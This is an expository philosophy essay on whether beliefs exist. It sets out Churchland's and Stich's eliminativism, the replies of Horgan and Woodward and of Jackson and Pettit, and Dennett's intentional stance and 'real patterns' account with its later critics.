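In *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) defend the existence of beliefs without relying on a language of thought. They admit that science could refute folk psychology, for instance by confirming a radical behaviourism like B. F. Skinner's, but see no good reason to expect that it will. They also distinguish folk psychology's principles from the claim that people have beliefs and desires, which is the eliminativists' main target. The principles describe what happens if someone has certain beliefs and desires, so they could be true even if nobody had any.

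Churchland's first objection is that folk psychology leaves too much unexplained, including memory, learning and perceptual illusions. Horgan and Woodward reply that cognitive psychologists have developed detailed theories of these using concepts that recognisably descend from belief and desire. They also question whether one theory should have to explain everything on Churchland's list. Optics was once held back by the expectation that it would explain facts that belong to the physiology of vision. Eighteenth-century chemists expected one theory to explain both how metals form compounds and why they shine, and critics objected when Lavoisier's chemistry explained only the compounds. This second reply is convincing about sleep or catching a fly ball, but less so about learning, since people acquire many beliefs by learning.

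Horgan and Woodward answer the complaint that folk psychology has stagnated by arguing that it has probably changed. They conjecture that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained behaviour more by lasting traits of character, and that people now pay more attention to situations and unconscious motives. Their evidence is thin, mostly a contrast between novelists such as Jane Austen and John Barth. Their better argument is that someone explaining a friend's behaviour is applying general principles, as a detective does, and isn't trying to discover new ones. People have long judged that a camel died for lack of water or that a rock broke a pot, and nobody concludes that such judgements are false just because they have hardly changed. Fodor likewise says that people should look for progress in the scientific psychology built on folk psychology, where he thinks it has been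 enormous.

Horgan and Woodward agree with Churchland that a reduction of folk psychology is unlikely. The theory is at least twenty-five centuries old, so its terms are unlikely to match those of modern science one by one. It might also be true of Martians with a completely different chemistry, in which case no single physical description would cover both Martians and humans.

But Horgan and Woodward deny that folk psychology is false if this reduction fails. They argue that Churchland has overlooked token identity, the view that each particular mental event is some brain event, even if no general law links kinds of mental event to kinds of brain event. Similarly, each purchase is some physical event, such as handing over coins or tapping a card, but no law of physics links purchases in general to one kind of physical event. Purchases still happen and have effects. Donald Davidson held a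 view like this about the mind, called anomalous monism. Horgan and Woodward would add that mental properties supervene on physical ones, meaning there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. If they are right, beliefs could cause behaviour just as folk psychologists suppose, without any reduction.

### Whether each belief needs its own part of the brain

Stich argued in 1983 that a mature cognitive psychology would probably posit nothing that could be identified with particular beliefs, and that if so, nobody has beliefs. Horgan and Woodward reply that he, like Churchland, demands an implausibly close fit between folk psychology and the theories that underlie it.

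One could require a less exact match between beliefs and brain states by allowing a belief to be spread across the brain and to share parts with other beliefs. Beliefs that shared parts could still be distinct, just as two bus routes can share most of their streets while only one is running late. But token identity requires each belief to be some state or event, and the network that Ramsey and colleagues built makes this difficult. If the belief that dogs have fur were identical with the whole set of connection strengths that stores it, every other belief in the network would be identical with that same set, and no belief could have an effect that the others lacked.

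A defender of beliefs could appeal to passing thoughts instead. When the network judges a sentence, its units take on a pattern of activity that can differ from one sentence to another. Each thought could then be a different event, while a stored belief would be only a disposition to have such thoughts. Fodor holds that beliefs cause things only when they are active in this way. On this view, Clouseau used his belief about the train if the thought of the train occurred to him and led to his conclusion. This partly answers the connectionist argument, but it requires such thoughts to occur, perhaps unconsciously, whenever people act on what they believe.

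### What distinguishes belief from the alchemist's spirits

Churchland used his alchemy story against functionalists, but it also applies to token identity. The alchemist who redefined being "ensouled by mercury" as a functional state could add that each case of ensoulment is a particular arrangement of atoms, though no law links ensoulment to one kind of arrangement. His claim would be consistent with chemistry but no reason to believe in spirits. So token identity shows only that beliefs could exist without a reduction. The evidence that they do exist has to come from the success of folk psychology.

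Chemists can predict the behavior of metals better than alchemists could, and can explain why some alchemical recipes worked, but no neuroscientist can predict Fodor's arrival better than the man who telephoned him. If "ensouled" is redefined to mean only "disposed to shine and melt", then someone who is told that copper is ensouled learns nothing else about copper. But someone who knows that Fodor believes he is lecturing in Arizona on Tuesday can predict that he will pack a bag, turn down a dinner in New York that evening and telephone if the airline cancels his flight.

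Folk psychology's advantage over neuroscience may not last. An alchemist in 1500 could also have said that nobody had a better theory of metals. If neuroscientists one day predict people's actions in other terms, and can explain why talk of beliefs worked so well without appealing to beliefs, folk psychology will be in the same position as alchemy is now. Churchland expects something like this to happen, but the comparison with alchemy is not evidence that it will.

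### How much a belief requires

*In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit, 1990) argues that there is already unusually strong evidence that people have beliefs. Jackson and Pettit agree that folk psychology could be radically mistaken about people, as it is about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs because it doesn't satisfy the theory. But they regard folk psychology as a purely functional theory, concerned only with causal roles. The brain therefore has to meet few requirements for a person to have beliefs, and people's behaviour is strong evidence that their brains meet them.

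If belief is purely a matter of roles, this argument is hard to resist. But a purely functional reading of "spirit" would also make the alchemist right, since copper really is in some state that makes it shine and melt. His mistake is to suppose that alchemists had meant nothing more by the word. Jackson and Pettit's argument therefore works only if people ordinarily mean no more by "belief" than a state with a certain role. Ramsey and colleagues think people also mean that the state is separate and can act on its own. Clouseau's case gives them some support, but it is less clear that people would stop calling him a believer if they learned that there was no fact about which belief he used.

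Stich came to doubt that disputes of this kind can settle whether beliefs exist, because he thinks no theory of reference is correct for seriously mistaken theories. This doubt weakens Churchland's argument more than it weakens the argument from success. Churchland has to show that if folk psychology is radically false, there are no beliefs, and Stich thinks nothing settles whether this follows. Someone who argues from success has to show that if folk psychology is roughly true, there are beliefs. If people have inner states that fit most of what they ordinarily say about beliefs, any reasonable theory of reference will count those states as beliefs.

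## The intentional stance and real patterns

Churchland and Fodor disagree about whether people have beliefs, but both expect the answer to depend on what is inside the head. Even token identity requires each belief to be some event in the brain. Daniel Dennett gives up this requirement too, and looks for beliefs in the patterns of people's behavior.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In Dennett's view, people see these patterns when they treat one another as rational agents. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, compared this with two other ways of making predictions, using the example of a computer that plays chess. Its opponent could try to work out its next move from any of three "stances":

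- From the physical stance, the opponent uses the laws of nature and the machine's exact physical state, and traces the electricity through every circuit until the machine prints its move. This works in principle, and it is the only way to predict a breakdown, but the calculation is hopelessly long.
- From the design stance, the opponent ignores the circuits and works through the program. The prediction is wrong if a part fails.
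- From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the machine as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and looks for its best move. The prediction is wrong if a part fails, and also if the program plays badly.

Even in 1971, Dennett thought the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent who refused to adopt the intentional stance toward such a program could only "accept its checkmates".

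John adopts the same stance when he predicts that Betty will stop at the red light. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains that people begin by assuming that others have the beliefs and desires they ought to have. Betty ought to believe whatever she has had a chance to learn that matters to her, so if she is awake and facing the light, John assumes she believes it is red. He would need a special explanation, such as the sun being in her eyes, to attribute a false belief to her.

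Dennett claims that to have beliefs is just to behave in ways that people can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance. This seems to count too many things as believers. One could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance predicts nothing about it that people didn't already know. But he counts a thermostat as a believer, though a very poor example of one.

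Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would exclude the thermostat too. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical. One mechanical rule covers everything it does, so we need not mention beliefs. Another animal may find food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and its movements may have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food. Bennett would allow talk of beliefs only when it unifies cases like these, which no single mechanical rule covers. This seems an improvement, because the reason for talking about beliefs no longer depends on the observer's ignorance of the mechanism.

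Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. Since they would have no use for the intentional stance, he worried that people might be believers only from the viewpoint of observers with human limitations. Dennett replies that when a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians could predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords, but they might not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. On his view, observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

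### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) gives a more exact account of what the Martians miss. It describes a printed frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black squares. Someone could send this frame as a "bit map", which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A message that gave the rule for the squares would be much shorter. If random noise has spoiled some of the dots, the sender has to add a list of exceptions to the rule.

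Dennett holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Data with no shorter description are random, a definition he takes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

A calculation that Dennett does not give illustrates how noise destroys the pattern. Suppose the printer flips each dot to the wrong colour with probability p. The most efficient list of exceptions then takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

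H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p).

With 1% noise, about nine dots are wrong, and listing them takes about 73 bits. With 25% noise, the list takes about 730 bits, so the rule for the bars still saves some bits. With 50% noise, the list takes all 900 bits, and the pattern is gone. These figures assume an efficient code for the list. Giving each wrong dot's number takes ten bits per dot, or about 2,250 bits with 25% noise, which is far more than the bit map.

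People may fail to notice a real pattern. If someone printed the same 900 bits as a string of letters and digits, hardly anyone would see the bars. People may also notice different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones relies on the bars and allows for many mistakes. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each bet. Both get rich, so Jones can fairly say that his simpler pattern is not an illusion.

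### From cells to a chess player

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, a world consisting of a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's future without error.

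Nothing moves at this level, because cells only switch on and off. But some groups of cells behave like moving objects. A "glider" is a group of five that reappears every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Dennett points out that an observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can skip most of the cell-by-cell calculation. These predictions are riskier, though, because stray debris can break up a glider.

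With enough such parts, one could in principle build a computer on the grid that could run any program. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. An observer who knew that this computer was playing chess could predict White's move by looking for the best one, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. But the prediction would be wrong if the program played badly or debris broke the machine.

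Dennett thinks that beliefs are related to the physical details of a person much as the chess computer's moves are related to the cells. You can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, but not by tracing the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves. The chess example shows that a world made only of cells can contain real patterns of other kinds. It doesn't show that beliefs could exist without matching structures in the brain, since the chess computer contains symbols for the pieces and their positions, so Fodor could accept everything Dennett says about it.

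### Dennett's place between Fodor and Churchland

Dennett compares five views of the pattern that folk psychologists describe:

- Fodor thinks that beliefs are real only if a matching pattern of symbols in the brain produces the pattern in behaviour.
- Donald Davidson thinks that beliefs are real, and that equally good accounts of what someone believes differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius.
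- Dennett calls his own view "mild realism". Beliefs are real patterns, but two real patterns may conflict.
- Richard Rorty thinks that the pattern exists only in the eye of the beholder.
- Churchland thinks that there are no beliefs.

Dennett replies to Rorty that folk psychology would then be no better than astrology. People have got rich by selling the patterns that astrologers see, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

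Fodor thinks that an orderly process in the brain makes behaviour orderly, and that noise then partly hides the order. Dennett made his frames this way, with a program that printed perfect bars and then spoiled some of the dots. But he also made similar bars by scattering black dots so that they clustered around five centres and thinned out between them. He then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step in the process specified an edge. Natural selection can likewise produce order without a blueprint, as when birds' wings conform to principles of aerodynamics that nothing in the bird represents.

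Beliefs and desires may also seem more precise than they are because people have to put them into words. In one of Dennett's jokes, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "How many?" The customer now has to name a number, though his desire was never that precise.

As Dennett says, none of this proves Fodor wrong, but it shows that the order in behaviour may have another explanation. Fodor's best evidence, though, was that thoughts tend to cause other thoughts that they support, and the examples of dots and wings do not involve reasoning. Dennett has to assume that evolution and learning have shaped brains to behave roughly as a rational agent would, and he leaves it to others to find out how. Stich thought that neural networks made this assumption more believable because they could imitate some intelligent behaviour without sentence-like symbols.

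In *Two Contrasts*, Dennett (1991) agrees with Churchland that another doctrine could in principle replace any part of folk psychology. But he thinks Churchland has only a hunch that this will happen. Neuroscientists may eventually predict much of what folk psychologists treat as noise, but their description of a person might be nearly as long as the bit map, which records every detail separately. For example, John would need far longer to work out from Betty's neurons whether she will stop at a traffic light than the light takes to change.

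This is a good reason to expect people to keep talking about beliefs, but a weaker reason to think that beliefs exist. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics because it is simpler than Einstein's, but few physicists conclude that gravity is exactly the kind of force Newton described. To show that beliefs exist, Dennett also has to claim that they are the pattern itself, rather than something people have supposed underlies it.

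### Two interpretations of Ella

Mild realism has an unwelcome consequence, which Dennett illustrates with a woman called Ella. Brown and Jones have each worked out what she believes and wants. They agree about most of it, and both usually predict her behaviour well. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones, and neither can learn from his mistakes how to improve. Now Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not.

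Suppose Ella does kill herself. Dennett thinks it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better, even if that seems obvious. Jones can treat the failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order the steak and not the lobster. A close look at her brain in the last seconds would no doubt have favoured Brown's interpretation, but that would mean leaving the intentional stance for a more detailed one. The two interpretations may be equally good over her whole life, in which case no deeper fact decides which one describes her real beliefs.

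Dennett still thinks an interpretation can be wrong. If Jones insists that Ella thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates, and needs another story to explain why she thought so, he is wrong. In *True Believers*, Dennett also says that radically different but equally good interpretations are a negligible problem in practice, at least for creatures as complex as humans.

Even so, an eliminativist could use Ella's case against folk psychology. People ordinarily assume that she either had decided to die or had not, regardless of what Brown and Jones can predict. If there may be no fact about whether she had decided, folk psychology is wrong about something important. Dennett can reply that most cases are not like Ella's, and that the bars in a frame are real even if nobody can say exactly where one of them ends.

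### Whether a pattern can cause anything

Horgan and Woodward defend beliefs but reject Dennett's way of defending them. In 1978 Dennett described beliefs as "idealized fictions" that people use to predict and explain actions. Horgan and Woodward take this to be instrumentalism, the view that talk of beliefs is useful for prediction and need not describe real inner states. They object that a fiction may help people predict behaviour but cannot cause it, whereas folk psychology treats beliefs as causes, as when someone says that Betty stopped *because* she believed the light was red.

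Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by cutting an object open. One critic objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and another, Fred Dretske, objected that they are real. Dennett is more interested in whether an abstract object is worth taking seriously. For example, he defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but scientists have no need for it.

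Dennett replies to the objection about causes in a footnote to *Real Patterns*, addressed to readers of a draft who had raised a similar objection. A restaurant puts a sign reading "Free Lunch" in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by there will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its colour. Dennett thinks that anyone who discovers this has discovered a causal power, even if no strict law links beliefs to crowds.

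This is a good reply if causes are whatever makes a difference when people vary them, a view that Woodward himself later did much to develop. That view also explains why predicting an effect isn't enough to make something its cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Someone who thinks a cause must be a particular event that produces its effect will still want to know which event Betty's belief was, and Dennett has no answer.

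### Whether there is room for mild realism

Baker argues in *Instrumental Intentionality* (1988) that Dennett's official theory conflicts with the way he uses its key concepts. She thinks instrumentalism therefore fails as a way to avoid choosing between scientifically respectable beliefs and no beliefs at all, though she allows that he may have changed his views. His papers do contain this kind of tension. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it, but in 1981 he called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. The compression criterion removes much of this tension because whether data have a shorter description does not depend on the observer, although observers still choose how much noise to tolerate.

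Stich also denied that there is a middle position between Fodor's realism about beliefs and eliminativism. He argued that if scientists explain behaviour best with sentence-like symbols, Fodor is right. If they explain it best with neural networks, beliefs are as real as Fodor says if folk psychology can be reduced to those networks, and don't exist if it can't. Stich added that folk psychology's usefulness doesn't help Dennett, since even lawyers who don't believe in God can talk about "acts of God".

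The third step is doubtful, since token identity allows beliefs to exist without a reduction. Stich's point about useful falsehoods is harder to answer. Navigators who describe the stars as lying on a sphere capture a real pattern in the night sky, but there is no sphere. Beliefs exist if "belief" names a pattern, as "glider" does, but they may not exist if it names something supposed to underlie the pattern, as "sphere" does.

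Bennett offers Dennett a way to avoid part of this problem. It may be true that Betty believes the light is red, even if the noun "belief" misleads people into looking for an item inside her, just as John can do something for Betty's sake although there are no sakes. Bennett also advises Dennett to stop talking about "stances", because the word makes him sound less realist than he is. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks much of what Dennett says is close to the truth, but wants to rebuild his notion of an intentional system without the instrumentalism. Dennett declines to say whether he is an instrumentalist or a realist, because he finds his view clearer than either label.

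### Too many patterns

By Dennett's criterion, the same data can contain many real patterns, and often this is harmless. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, gives the example of sea level. Oceanographers find a huge bulge around the equator, which they explain by the Earth's rotation. The same measurements also show broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and smaller variations due to tides, currents and wind.

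But McAllister argues that the criterion cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set can be divided into noise and any pattern one likes, so there are infinitely many ways to divide it. How much a pattern shortens the description depends partly on the other causes that affected the data. If those causes change, the pattern may no longer shorten the description, even though the pattern's own cause still operates. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, in which case calling beliefs real patterns does little to defend them.

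Dennett could reply that the bars are real in a frame with 1% noise but not in one with 50%, and that his criterion should imply this. He could add that belief talk, unlike astrology, predicts what happens next. But compression alone does not determine which patterns reveal distinct causes in the world, which is McAllister's question.

People cannot keep track of infinitely many patterns, so their minds must somehow choose. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, suggests that brains balance the simplicity of a model against its errors. Take the string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times costs 2 bits to state but gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice costs 8 bits and gets 2 digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the whole string costs 16. (Repeating "01101110" twice, which Gładziejewski doesn't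 consider, fits exactly and costs 8.)

According to a theory called predictive coding, brains do something similar by predicting sensory input and encoding only the errors. If brains work this way, people may see one another as believers because it makes behaviour easier to predict. But Gładziejewski sets aside the question of which patterns are best, so the theory does not settle whether Brown or Jones is right about Ella. Gładziejewski also describes a large language model as a compressed version of its training text. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to the structure of language in both human minds and neural networks.

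In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Tyler Millhouse proposes a stricter test based on how much interpretation it takes to find a pattern in a physical system. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The summary gives the example of a dead salmon whose brain scan seemed to show activity when analysed carelessly. The chess computer in the Game of Life should do well on this test, because one set of instructions translates its gliders into chess moves for the whole game. Reading a game into cells that flickered at random would require a new instruction for every move.

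The test is harder to apply to people because it seems to require a compact way of reading their beliefs from their physical states, and nobody has one. If neuroscientists found one, the case that beliefs are real would be stronger than Dennett's criterion makes it. If every belief needed its own complicated translation, Churchland could use that as evidence against the reality of beliefs, even if folk psychology kept predicting as well as it does now.
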